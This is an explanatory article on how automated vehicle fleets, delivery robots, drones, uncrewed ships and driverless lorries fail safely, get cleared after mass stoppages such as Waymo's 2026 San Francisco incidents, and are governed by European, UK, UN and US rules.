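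Some data cannot wait for a staged rollout. A warning that the traffic lights are out in one district is useful only if it reaches every car there at once. The company can limit the damage from a faulty message by restricting what urgent messages may change. For instance, a message could mark a street as closed or a signal as dark but never alter how the car steers or brakes.

### Bad data and missing servers

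Each vehicle can also check new data before using it. A car that receives a map can test whether every field is present, whether the roads connect, and whether the map differs from yesterday's much more than usual. If the map fails, the car keeps the old one and reports the problem. Such checks can go wrong, as CrowdStrike's did when its validator compared the file with a definition that did not match the program. The safest check is to load the new data into an isolated copy of the program that will read it.

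Validation catches malformed data better than false data. A map that shows a closed ramp as open can have every field in order.

A vehicle needs its route, its map and a list of stopping places stored on board so that it can finish its trip or park if it loses contact with the server. The rule for when to stop matters as much as the stored data. If every car stops after ten seconds without contact, an 11-second interruption stops the whole fleet. A car that can still drive safely could instead finish its ride, accept no new one, and park within half an hour.

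A vehicle running without the cloud loses remote assistance and news of road closures, and its passengers may lose contact with customer service. A company that discovers a dangerous defect also needs a way to take every car off the road quickly, so it cannot make the vehicles fully independent of its servers. But it could instruct the cars to park instead of halt, and it could require two people to approve the command before it goes to the entire fleet.

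### Splitting the fleet

A company can divide its vehicles into groups with separate servers, certificates and release dates. Suppose it splits the 1,000 vehicles into ten groups of 100, and a shared cause hits only one group at a time. With *β* at 1%, each group still stops once in 11 years, so one of the ten stops about every 14 months. Total blocked time stays the same, but each stop involves 100 vehicles instead of 1,000.

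The split is worthwhile if harm grows faster than the number of stopped cars, which is likely once they block each other and need the same tow trucks. If harm grows with the square of the number, the split cuts the harm from shared causes to a tenth.

Real groups would not be fully independent. If a fifth of the shared causes still affected every group, the whole fleet would stop about once in 57 years. Grouping also gives no protection against outside events such as a blackout, which affects every car in the district whichever server it uses.

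The effect of a failure also depends on where each group operates. If each group served one neighbourhood, a server failure could fill that neighbourhood with stopped cars. Mixing the groups across the city would leave nine working robotaxis for every stopped one on most streets. Dividing the fleet does mean maintaining more servers and running several software versions on the road, each of which needs its own safety argument.

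### Different software for different vehicles

Groups of vehicles that run the same program still share its defects, just as two identical computers in one car do. In principle, a company could give half its fleet a driving system written by another team.

An experiment suggests that using independently written programs prevents shared failures less than one might expect. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program, and ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 of the cases, two or more versions failed together, about ten times as many as independent errors would have produced. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and programmers made different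 mistakes in those parts that caused failures on the same inputs.

Those were student programs from the 1980s, far smaller than a driving system, but the same explanation applies. A junction where a police officer is directing traffic because the lights are out is difficult for any driving software, whoever wrote it. A second driving system would also take years to build. Diversity is more practical in smaller parts, such as the program that plans an emergency stop or the mobile network that carries the vehicle's messages.

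### Restarting and pausing

Recovery can cause a second failure. When a server comes back, 1,000 vehicles may all try to log in at once. If the server can handle 20 log-ins a second, most attempts time out, and if the vehicles all retry after the same interval, they overload it again. The usual remedy is jitter, a random delay for each vehicle. Spread over five minutes, the log-ins arrive at about three a second. Cars stopped in traffic lanes should get the shortest delays, because a five-minute wait there could hold up a tram.

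Jitter also works for certificates. If the certificates of 1,000 vehicles expire on random days over three months, a broken renewal system disables only about 11 vehicles a day, so operators can repair it before the rest drop out. Jitter does not help when the server's own certificate expires, so someone has to track that date.

Pausing dispatch, so that cars accept no new rides, limits how many vehicles run into a problem that is still spreading. Deciding when to pause is difficult, but the independence calculation can help. In the example fleet, coincidence alone would leave seven vehicles stopped at the same time only about once in nine years. A company that sees seven stopped can therefore be fairly sure that they share a cause, while the other 993 can still move. It could then automatically pause dispatch and any current rollout, before it knows the cause.

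Real stops also cluster for ordinary reasons, such as rain or the evening rush, so the threshold would need to be higher than seven. A mistaken pause loses some rides but does little other harm. Such an alarm would have come too late in Wuhan if the cars all stopped within seconds, but it suits events that build up over minutes, as the San Francisco blackout did.

### Deliberate attacks

An attacker who could send updates or commands to a fleet would be another common cause. Kröger and Brettin list both cyberattacks and ordinary failures of the traffic management system as reasons a vehicle might stop. Most of the same defences apply, especially separate credentials for each group and limits on what a central command can do. But an attacker can deliberately wait for the worst moment and try to reach every group at once, so a value of *β* estimated from past breakdowns would not cover attacks.

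### Agreeing where to stop

If these defences fail and many vehicles have to stop, they can still avoid blocking each other. Suppose 60 robotaxis in one district each head for the nearest free kerb space. Several will choose the same one, and those that arrive late may end up in a traffic lane. Kröger and Brettin describe a "concerted" minimal risk manoeuvre, in which several vehicles coordinate their stops, and credit the idea to Vu and colleagues (2023).

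Warg, Thorsén and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles*, distinguish cooperative vehicles, which help each other while pursuing their own goals, from collaborative ones, which share a task, such as a digger loading a truck. Robotaxis with different destinations would be cooperative. The paper also sets out four classes of cooperation from an SAE standard. Applied to an emergency stop, they could work as follows:

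- **Status-sharing:** a car reports where it has stopped and how much room is left beside it.
- **Intent-sharing:** a car announces the space it is heading for, so that others choose different ones.
- **Agreement-seeking:** two cars that want the same space settle which of them takes it.
- **Prescriptive:** the road authority orders vehicles to keep a street clear, and they comply.

*Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (Coll-Perales, Schulte-Tigges and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of a prototype roadside unit that communicates with approaching cars by radio. The cars could not drive themselves through roadworks ahead, so their human drivers had to take over. If every car asked its driver to do so at the same place, several drivers close together would be readjusting to driving at once. The unit therefore gave each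 car its own place to hand over control. It also sent the location of a free parking space in case the driver did not respond.

In the field trials, this kept nearby cars from handing over close together and helped them find a place to stop. Earlier simulations cited in the paper found that spreading out the handovers reduced the probability of cars coming within three seconds of a collision by 88%. These results offer little evidence about 60 empty robotaxis in a blackout, because they concern cars with drivers on a prepared stretch of road, and most of the simulated benefit came from drivers taking over at different times. The Swedish project that studied coordinated stops developed its methods mainly in theory, with some simulations, according to Vinnova's *SALIENCE4CAV* (2024).

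Coordination needs communication, which may be what has failed. Direct radio between vehicles works without the mobile network, but only over short distances and only if different companies' cars use the same protocol. A company could also have its server assign each car a different stopping place while the connection works, and update it every minute or so. If the connection then drops, each car already has a place to go, though somebody may have parked there in the meantime.

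Coordination cannot create more space either. If the district has 40 free spaces for 60 robotaxis, it can at most send the other 20 to streets with no tram line, fire station or hospital entrance.

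## How is a stranded vehicle cleared from the road?

Most engineering papers on fallback cover only what happens until the vehicle stops. Kröger and Brettin knew of no earlier work on how an automated vehicle returns to traffic from a minimal risk condition, so they worked through the options.

### Stay, rejoin, limp or wait for collection

A remote assistant can leave the vehicle where it is, return it to traffic, have it drive with reduced capability to a better place, or send somebody to collect it. The right choice depends on where and why the vehicle stopped, and on a health check of whether the cause is gone and which parts still work.

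Suppose a car has lost one of its two power supplies and stopped in a motorway lane. Applied to this case, Kröger and Brettin's reasoning gives roughly the following sequence:

1. Has the cause gone? If both supplies are working again, the car can prepare to rejoin the traffic.
2. If not, can the car still move? If it can't, it has to stay in the lane until somebody collects it.
3. Is moving safer than staying? On a motorway it usually is, but the remote connection could drop halfway, or the fault could make the car swerve into a faster lane. Other drivers may also have got used to a stationary car and not expect it to move.
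4. Once the car is on the shoulder, is the risk there acceptable? If so, the assistant has time to arrange collection. If not, the car may have to limp to the next exit on its one remaining supply.

Many of the scenarios end with a partly defective car driving again for a short distance, and the assistant is responsible for that decision. The reviewed rules don't cover it. For example, they don't specify whether a car that has lost its backup power may continue at all.

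A car that stopped because of heavy rain can drive again without repair once the weather improves. Even then, the assistant may decide to keep it on the shoulder, because pulling out into fast traffic could be riskier than staying. Pulling out is less risky on city streets, where other vehicles are slower and their drivers are used to stopped cars. In some cases both staying and moving carry an unacceptable risk, and Kröger and Brettin warn that choosing between them could also cause legal problems.

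The assistant makes these decisions mostly with data from the stranded car, whose sensors or power supply may have failed. Kröger and Brettin expect mistakes, especially when an urgent case follows a long quiet period, but they think experience will make mistakes less common.

### Whether a person has to approve the restart

The international standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction with the system before a vehicle resumes operation. Under the European Union's looser regulation, the vehicle's own checks can be enough. In Germany, the vehicle proposes manoeuvres for returning to traffic, and the remote person accepts one or, if the vehicle requests it, suggests another. In Switzerland, if the system cannot drive away by itself, only a driver at the scene may move the vehicle.

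Having a person approve each restart becomes slow when many cars stop at once. If a lost connection makes 800 robotaxis park and each restart takes two minutes of an assistant's time, 20 assistants need 80 minutes to restart them all. Approving the cars in groups would be faster, but an assistant could then overlook a car with a second problem, such as a person standing in front of it.

Kröger and Brettin think an improved automated driving system could check its own health, plan most of its return to traffic and carry out the plan. They consider this feasible but very demanding, and expect some uncertainty to remain however much companies spend. Their long-term goal is to do without remote help, but they regard both remote help and visits to the vehicle as indispensable while automated vehicles are still new.

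### From hand signals to manual control

A police officer who finds a robotaxi in the way will probably try waving it on. Waymo designed its Jaguar cars to respond to the usual signals from first responders, according to its *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025). But first responders in Austin told their city council that Waymo's cars don't always respond well, especially to police on motorcycles, as WIRED reported in *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* (2026). A car boxed in by other vehicles could not move even if it recognized the signal.

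The officer can also contact Waymo by calling its hotline for first responders or scanning a code on the front side windows. Waymo's staff can then talk through the car's speakers, lower the windows and unlock the doors. In Austin, reaching somebody had sometimes taken up to three minutes. It took much longer in the San Francisco blackout. A California law now requires an answer within 30 seconds. Other drivers may not know whom to call. One woman stuck behind two Waymo cars for 50 minutes eventually phoned the police, according to Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move*.

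If the car still doesn't move, the officer can drive it. Pressing any of the disengage buttons on the steering wheel starts a call with Waymo's staff, who may verify the officer's identity before they authorise manual mode. The officer cannot release the parking brake or change gear until then. During the Austin shooting, the ambulance had to look for another route. An officer took nearly a minute to disengage the system and drive the car away, and Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes, Axios reported.

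Manual control works well for one car, but in a mass stoppage every car needs both an officer and an available member of Waymo's staff. Letting officers take over without calling Waymo would remove the need for the staff member but would also make the cars easier to steal.

The car will not drive itself while any door is open, so opening one is a quick way to keep it still. This protects firefighters working around the car, but a passenger who leaves a door open can strand it.

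### Field crews and tow trucks

Waymo has its own roadside team and uses local towing companies, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), but it declined to say how often they are called out. Waymo pays tow operators in Los Angeles about $22 to $24 to close a door and $60 to $80 for a tow, according to Jacobs' *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20*. One operator said her crews could spend 10 minutes to an hour just finding the car, and that some streets are too narrow for a full-size truck.

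Waymo recommends a flatbed tow truck and warns that towing the Jaguar with any of its wheels on the ground can seriously damage it. If firefighters cannot reach Waymo in an emergency, they may move the car by any suitable means, though this will probably damage the sensors.

A flat battery, which some cars had on 4 July, makes a stranded car harder to clear. The Jaguar's large driving battery charges a small 12-volt battery that runs its ordinary electrical systems. A car that has just run out of driving power may still have 12-volt power. Once that is gone too, nobody can shift the car out of park or release its parking brake in the normal way, so an officer authorised to drive it could not even let it roll to the kerb.

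Crews have to reach the cars on the same roads the cars are blocking. Suppose 10 crews have to collect 60 cars, and each job takes 45 minutes, including 30 minutes of driving and searching. The crews finish in four and a half hours, or seven and a half if the jam doubles the driving and searching time. Placing crews nearby in advance would help at a planned event such as a fireworks display, but not in a sudden power cut.

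Crews can save time by first removing the car that is blocking the others. On 4 July, a disabled Waymo car at Lake and Arguello streets held up a line of other robotaxis, which waited behind it instead of driving around, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Removing that car might have freed the whole line. Sam Gebler, president of the San Francisco firefighters' union, has described the same pattern, in which the first car gets confused and "the rest turn into paperweights", in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026).

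The phone network can fail while cars are stranded. Many people around the Presidio lost mobile service on the evening of July 4, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). It is unclear from the report whether the cars lost their connections too. If they did, remote staff could not have helped them, and officers would have had trouble calling for authorisation to drive them.

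### Should the passenger get out?

Waymo asks riders to stay seated with their seatbelts on, but lets them decide for themselves whether to leave. Its staff can speak to them through the car. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004 (Tier 2)* (2026), which updates its passenger safety plan for California's regulator, describes an in-car screen prompt for reporting an urgent need and a tool that lets staff arrange a replacement ride after an interrupted trip. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that some passengers got out on 4 July. Getting out is reasonable when the traffic around the car is barely moving.

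The choice is much harder on a fast road, because another vehicle may hit the stopped car, but a passenger who leaves has to walk across moving traffic. In the earlier illustrative figures, a car stopped in a motorway lane accumulates 40 points of crash risk a minute. If walking to the edge of the road adds 1,000 points, staying in the car is safer for waits of up to 25 minutes. If there is no safe place to stand at the edge, as on some elevated roads, staying is safer for longer.

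A passenger therefore needs to know how long the wait will be. An overly optimistic estimate, like the five minutes shown to one passenger in Wuhan, can lead people to stay in the more dangerous place.

Kröger and Brettin mention "smart" door locks as a possible improvement based on their scenarios, but don't describe how the locks would work. Such a lock could save a life by keeping a confused passenger off a motorway, but it could also trap someone in a burning car, so it would need a release that works without power or a network connection.

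Other people can also endanger a passenger. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported that vandalism of a Waymo car had left its passenger helpless and at serious risk. When a car will not drive at people standing in front of it, the passenger can escape only on foot, past the attackers.

Some passengers can't decide because they are asleep. Austin recorded 99 emergency calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Remote staff first try to wake the passenger through the speakers. If that fails, company procedures often require them to call 911, and an ambulance crew may have to treat the sleeping passenger as a possible heart attack patient.

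Waymo did not immediately cancel trips during the blackout, which kept more cars on the road but avoided leaving riders on dark streets. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response programme, told San Francisco's supervisors in March 2026 that Waymo made this choice because it aims to get riders safely to their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

### Who should do this work?

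San Francisco officials say moving robotaxis is not the city's job. At the same hearing, Cooper pointed out that Waymo had helped train 1,000 of the city's first responders through an online programme. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood replied that Waymo still seemed to expect first responders to provide roadside assistance and was only offering to train them to do it better, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

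Waymo says that it added manual control because first responders requested it, and that it does not want manual control to become the default. A fire crew may want a way to move a car that is blocking a hydrant and still object to having to do so regularly.

KQED reported that, by Waymo's count, its own crews and tow trucks made 62 retrievals during the blackout and first responders moved two cars. Responders did a small share of the physical work by that count, but it excludes the time dispatchers spent on the phone and the police officers who, Futurism reported, helped by calling the company or a tow truck. The two cars that responders moved may also have been the most urgent to clear.

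This also happens outside blackouts. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* reports at least six cases in which first responders had to move a Waymo car. In August 2025, a fire closed the road ahead of a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in Redwood City, and the highway patrol turned the traffic around. A Waymo employee said that "unfortunately our car is not able to turn around" and wanted officers to drive it away and arrange transport for the passenger. An officer drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call, according to Blasting News.

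The best argument for using first responders is speed. They are often already at the scene and can move a car in about a minute, while a field crew may need half an hour. When an ambulance is waiting, an officer should move the car. But a company that can count on free help has less reason to pay for enough crews of its own. Charging the company for each removal would let first responders keep moving cars in emergencies without leaving the public to pay for it.

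Waymo agreed at the hearing that the city's first responders were removing too many of its cars, according to SFCTA. The company offered more training for its hotline staff and a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It also promised to keep a line of communication open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and discussed using delivery workers from companies such as DoorDash to help stalled cars. But it would not say how many extra staff it had hired for emergencies, and it did not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software.

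Four months later, the Independence Day fireworks tested these promises. Waymo said its roadside team had "worked quickly" with the authorities to clear its cars, but witnesses said several had sat motionless for hours.

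## How do delivery robots, drones and uncrewed ships handle the same failures?

A robotaxi with working brakes can stay stopped for as long as necessary. A drone can hover only until its battery runs low, and a ship whose engines fail drifts with the wind and current. A delivery robot can stop almost at once, but on a narrow pavement it may block someone who has no other way through.

### Delivery robots on the pavement

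Most pavement robots are wheeled boxes that carry food at about walking pace. At 3 miles an hour, a robot that reacts in half a second and brakes moderately needs only about a metre to stop, so stopping where it is is the natural response to almost any problem. A delayed video feed also matters much less to a remote driver at that speed than it would with a car. The American operator Coco Robotics says human "safety pilots" monitor its robots in real time.

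Where the robot stops on the pavement can determine whether a wheelchair user can get past. A robot 60 centimetres wide that stops in the middle of a pavement 1.6 metres wide leaves half a metre on each side, but a wheelchair needs about 90 centimetres. At the edge, the same robot would leave a metre. Most pedestrians can step into the road, but a wheelchair user needs a dropped kerb to do so.

Most evidence of such blockages comes from individual reports. In 2025, a man on a mobility scooter filmed a robot that repeatedly braked in front of him and cut him off as he tried to pass (Landymore, *Delivery Robot Gets Stuck on Train Tracks, Gets Obliterated by Locomotive*). MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* reports that Ardy Kassakhian, a councillor in Glendale, California, has seen a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person, as well as broken-down robots in the way. In Santa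 Monica, where Coco has 50 to 100 robots, the official in charge of the programme said complaints were infrequent (Tu, 2026, *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*).

Complaints are a poor measure of obstruction, since a person who has to turn back may not know whom to contact. Researchers at Northern Arizona University have used video to study how closely robots and pedestrians pass each other on campus, but this doesn't measure how often robots block the way. No published study appears to have measured how long stopped robots block pavements. Delivery robot companies could supply the data. Tu reports that they have been more willing than Waymo to share information with cities. Coco already sends the locations of obstacles such as badly parked scooters to a navigation app for blind people, and could add the locations of its own stranded robots.

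In the best-documented stranding, a Coco robot stopped on a level crossing in Miami on 15 January 2026 and stayed there for about 15 minutes, until a passenger train destroyed it. Nobody was hurt. The company blamed a "rare hardware failure", according to Fox Business' *SEE IT*. Remote monitoring is little help if a hardware failure leaves the robot unable to move.

A delivery driver who saw the robot contacted Coco, but the train arrived within minutes. The Straits Times' *Uber Eats delivery robot stuck on track loses high-speed stand-off with train* notes that a train at speed may need more than a kilometre to stop. The railway, unlike Coco, could have stopped the train, and American crossings carry a sign with the railway's emergency number. Neither news report mentions a call to the railway. A company whose robots cross tracks should call the railway automatically as soon as a robot fails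 to clear them, before anyone tries to work out what is wrong.

Evidence about emergency scenes is weaker. Landymore mentions robots driving through crime scenes, and John Roberts, who is campaigning to suspend the robots in Chicago, cited reports to MyJoyOnline that they had blocked emergency vehicles. Neither account gives a date, place or length of delay, so they cannot be compared with San Francisco's dispatch records on robotaxis.

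A small, slow robot can cause serious harm if a larger vehicle has to avoid it. On 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies robot entered a crossing in Tallinn on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply and hit it, and standing passengers fell. The city's transport company said up to nine people were injured, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* (2026). Starship said the robot misread the light because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals. The company kept its other robots away from the junction while it investigated, which was sensible because they might all share the flaw.

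Robots can also get in each other's way. On 31 August 2026, a cluster of Coco robots filled a Chicago pavement after a "deployment error" made several of them reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). This resembled a robotaxi fleet failure on a smaller scale, because one error affected several robots in a space too small for them.

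### Drones and the lost link

Delivery drones mostly fly a stored route by themselves while a remote pilot supervises. If the radio connection fails, which pilots call a lost link, the motors and navigation usually still work. The aircraft then has to decide what to do before its battery runs out. Autopilot software such as the open-source program PX4 offers several responses, and an operating company might arrange them like this:

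1. **Hover.** The drone holds its position for a short time in case the signal returns. A winged drone circles instead.
2. **Return.** It climbs to a height that clears obstacles and flies back to base.
3. **Divert.** If wind, low battery or a closed base rules out a return, it flies to a nearer landing site.
4. **Land.** If it cannot reach any prepared site, it comes down where it is, ideally after its cameras have checked the ground.
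5. **Cut power.** If it is out of control or about to leave its permitted area, it shuts off its motors and falls, with a parachute if it has one.

To return or divert, a drone follows a contingency route that planners prepare before take-off. The planners divide the flight into sections and give each section a landing site and a route to it that avoids crowds, tall buildings and other aircraft. The drone stores these routes on board, so it can follow them without a radio link.

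The battery limits how long the drone can hover before it must leave. If *B* is the flying time left, *d* the distance to the landing site, *v* the speed over the ground and *R* the time reserved for landing and errors, the longest hover is

*B* − *d*/*v* − *R*.

A drone that is 6 kilometres from base and flies at 20 metres per second needs five minutes to return. If it has 10 minutes of flying time left and keeps three in reserve, it can hover for two minutes before heading back. A headwind that cuts its speed to 15 metres per second reduces the hovering time to 20 seconds. The rule for when to head back therefore has to use the current wind and battery level, not a fixed timer.

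Contingency routes also help protect other aircraft, because air traffic controllers who know where a drone will go after losing its link can keep other traffic away from that path. In the United States, a drone with a transponder can send the code 7400 to show controllers that it has lost its link. But a drone that has also lost satellite navigation may not be able to follow its route, so it needs another way to work out its position or a safe way to descend immediately.

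Even a controlled landing can go badly. On 29 September 2022, a delivery drone from Wing, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, made a precautionary landing in Logan, near Brisbane, and came down on an 11,000-volt power line. Current passed across the drone, which caught fire and fell. About 2,000 customers lost power for roughly 45 minutes, and some 300 for about three hours. Wing said the outage began two hours after the landing, while crews were recovering the drone. Wing's staff could not safely have removed it, because only the electricity company can work on a live line.

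Drones can fail together too. At a light show over Melbourne's Docklands in July 2023, wind stronger than the aircraft could handle brought down more than 400 of 500 drones, most of them into the harbour. Spare radio equipment would not have prevented the losses.

### Ships that cannot simply stop

A ship that loses power coasts and then drifts. A small ship drifting sideways at half a knot from the middle of a channel 300 metres wide reaches the edge in about 10 minutes. The container ship *Dali*, which had a full crew, lost power while leaving Baltimore in March 2024. The crew dropped an anchor, but the ship hit a bridge about four minutes after the first blackout. The bridge collapsed, killing six workers, and the main channel did not fully reopen until June.

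The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code covers cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is not mandatory. The agency expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

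The code in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) distinguishes the operational design domain of each system on board from the "operational envelope" of the whole ship, meaning its capabilities and limits. If a radar leaves its design domain but the ship can still operate within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state and may carry on. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state. If it deviates further, contingency plans apply. A ship that is outside its envelope and not in a fallback state can be in an "unsafe state".

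The code sets these conditions for fallback states:

- The designers must define in advance how the ship enters and leaves each one, in a form that they can test.
- The response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment.
- Being in the state should not create an intolerable risk.
- Depending on the risk assessment, the ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time.
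- The ship should be able to notify its crew or remote staff when it enters the state, and its electrical supply should be able to sustain it there.

The definition includes recovery, unlike those in most of the road rules that Kröger and Brettin reviewed. The code allows different fallback states for different ships. A ship in open water might slow down and keep its heading, while one near a port might hold its position with thrusters or drop anchor. The ship has to monitor the quality of its connection and enter a fallback state when necessary, but losing the connection does not automatically trigger one.

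Anchoring and towing are harder with nobody on deck, so the code requires that anchors can be released remotely or autonomously during a fallback. The same applies to emergency towing gear if there is no other quick way to deploy it. An anchor works only where the water is shallow enough and the bottom will hold it, and it may damage a cable or pipeline.

The fallback conditions do not mention delays to other traffic. A ship that anchors safely across a harbour entrance might meet them while closing the port, much as a robotaxi can reach a minimal risk condition in front of a tram. The committee did consider some fleet problems. Abnormal conditions affecting more than one autonomous ship should trigger an alarm, which has higher priority than an ordinary alert. If a control centre approved to handle one ship takes on a second, the authorities may need to review the approval. The American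 robotaxi companies described no comparable check on staffing in their letters to Senator Markey. Few crewless ships are in service, so there is little evidence of how well any of this works.

### Driverless lorries on fast roads

A driverless lorry can stop and stay stopped, but it needs more room than a car. American lorries can be 8.5 feet wide, which leaves 18 inches on a typical 10-foot motorway shoulder. An 80,000-pound vehicle is also difficult to tow. FreightWaves' *Nobody Is Asking the Hard Questions* points out that a human driver may hear a tyre losing pressure or smell an electrical fault before a sensor detects it, and then chooses where to stop and sets out warning triangles.

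US rules require the driver of a stopped lorry to put out three warning devices within 10 minutes, two of them about 100 feet away, one in each direction. Near a bend or the crest of a hill, one must be placed 100 to 500 feet away, on the side where the view is blocked. A lorry with nobody on board cannot do this. On 7 October 2026, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates commercial lorries, exempted Aurora from this rule for five years. Other companies with level 4 lorries can use the exemption if they notify the agency and meet its conditions.

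These lorries may use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead of warning triangles. The beacons must start within five minutes and be visible from the front and rear, and the ordinary hazard lights must stay on, according to *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026). Companies must also report, within five days, any crash that happens while the beacons are required.

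The main objection is that a light on the cab may warn drivers too late. In Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026), a commenter named Michael Eaton argues that triangles not only make a lorry visible but also warn drivers well before they reach it. A driver at 65 mph who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes firmly needs about 170 metres to stop. If a bend hides the lorry until the driver is 100 metres away, the driver will see a light on the cab too late to stop, though there may still be time to change lanes. A triangle 500 feet (about 150 metres) behind the lorry could warn the driver before the bend.

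The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association also asked what would happen if the lorry overturned or its lights failed. The FMCSA replied that triangles can fall over too, and that drivers may place them badly or be too injured to place them. It had no data suggesting that beacons fail more often than triangles, according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026). The reply is fair on reliability but doesn't address the objection about bends.

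Aurora's own evidence is thin. Land Line's *Driverless trucks seek exemption to avoid regulatory roadblock* (2026) reports that, under an earlier waiver, 34 of Aurora's lorries drove more than 500,000 miles in three months and used the beacons for nearly 10 hours in total without a fault. That shows that the lights work but gives little evidence that other drivers avoid the lorry. Even if there were no collisions in those 10 hours, the true rate could still be as high as about one every three hours, at 95% confidence. Choosing routes with wide shoulders and clear views would reduce the risk more reliably than a brighter light.

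### Which robotaxi lessons carry over

The times in the table are rough estimates for ordinary conditions.

| Machine | Safest available fallback | How long it can hold it | What it can block | Who can remove it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robotaxi | Parking place or kerb, clear of traffic | Days, though remote contact ends when the battery does | Traffic lanes, trams, ambulances | Remote assistant, authorised officer, field crew, tow truck |
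| Delivery robot | Edge of the pavement, away from ramps and tracks | Days, with the same limit on contact | Wheelchair users, dropped kerbs, level crossings | Remote driver or field crew; often a passer-by |
| Delivery drone | Prepared landing site | Minutes in the air; indefinitely on the ground | Airspace, roads, power lines | Field crew, or the electricity company if it is on a line |
| Uncrewed ship | Holding position or anchoring outside the channel | Days with fuel or a firm anchorage; minutes if drifting near land | Channels, harbour entrances, bridges | Tugs, salvage crew or a crew put on board |
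| Driverless lorry | Off the motorway, or a wide shoulder with a clear view | Hours, while the warning lights have power | Shoulder or traffic lane | Mechanic, relief driver or heavy tow truck |

All five machines need a fallback that works without a connection, and a shared cause can make many machines in any fleet fail at once. Waiting for a remote assistant suits a delivery robot at the edge of a pavement, but it works less well for a drone, which has to leave while it still has enough charge, or a drifting ship, which may have only minutes. Drones and ships therefore need a deadline for choosing between moving and waiting, after which they act on a stored plan whether or not anyone has answered.

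These machines differ most in how they can be removed after a failure. A police officer can drive a robotaxi away, and a passer-by can often push a small robot aside, but neither can move a ship or take a drone off a power line, so the operating company needs agreements with tug owners, electricity companies and railways before anything goes wrong. It also needs their emergency numbers, because the people who can remove the machine, or stop the traffic heading for it, may not know it is there.

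## What do laws and standards require?

Most laws on driverless vehicles are meant to prevent crashes. They require a vehicle to stop safely when it cannot continue driving, but few limit how long it may block a road or specify who pays to move it.

### Europe and the United Nations

In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 sets the technical conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. A vehicle that cannot continue must aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared and stop in the safest place it can reach, given the traffic and the road. It may brake harder after a severe failure. It may drive on once its own checks or a person has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. Remote staff may help the vehicle but not drive it. The regulation originally covered only small series, up to 1,500 cars of each type a year, but in March 2025 the European Commission announced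 plans to lift that limit, starting with automated parking.

None of this deals with congestion. Member states keep control of traffic rules and local transport services, so each has to decide what happens to a robotaxi that blocks a tram.

In 2021, Germany created the role of technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch off the automated driving system and approve the manoeuvres it proposes. When a vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must immediately contact the passengers and take steps to protect traffic. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification. The vehicle's keeper has to store data whenever a supervisor intervenes, and a federal authority can demand the records. But the law sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, and one person could not carry out a supervisor's duties for 50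 stranded cars at once.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company that runs them with nobody in charge on board will need an operator's licence. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Before granting a passenger permit, ministers must consult the traffic authorities and emergency services that the service is likely to affect substantially. A service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local taxi-licensing authority, which gives British cities a veto that San Francisco lacks.

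A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving would let the countries that apply it recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It would require an audited safety management system, a safety case and reports on vehicles in use. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026, and the forum responsible for vehicle rules scheduled its vote for June. If approved then, the regulation would normally take effect in early 2027. The draft leaves largely open where a vehicle should stop after a failure, as the dispute over minimal risk conditions showed. The United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, does not take part in this mutual recognition, so the UN has prepared a parallel text for such countries.

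### Federal law in the United States

The federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, and the states decide who may drive on their roads. Federal work in 2026 has mostly aimed to remove obstacles to driverless cars. In January, NHTSA asked which of its safety standards had become "vestigial" and received nearly 40 comments, according to Inside Global Tech (2026). Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* counts eight planned rulemakings that would adapt ten vehicle standards to automated driving. The federal truck regulator is also preparing a proposal on testing and deploying automated trucks, as FleetOwner's *FMCSA's 2026 regulatory agenda* reports.

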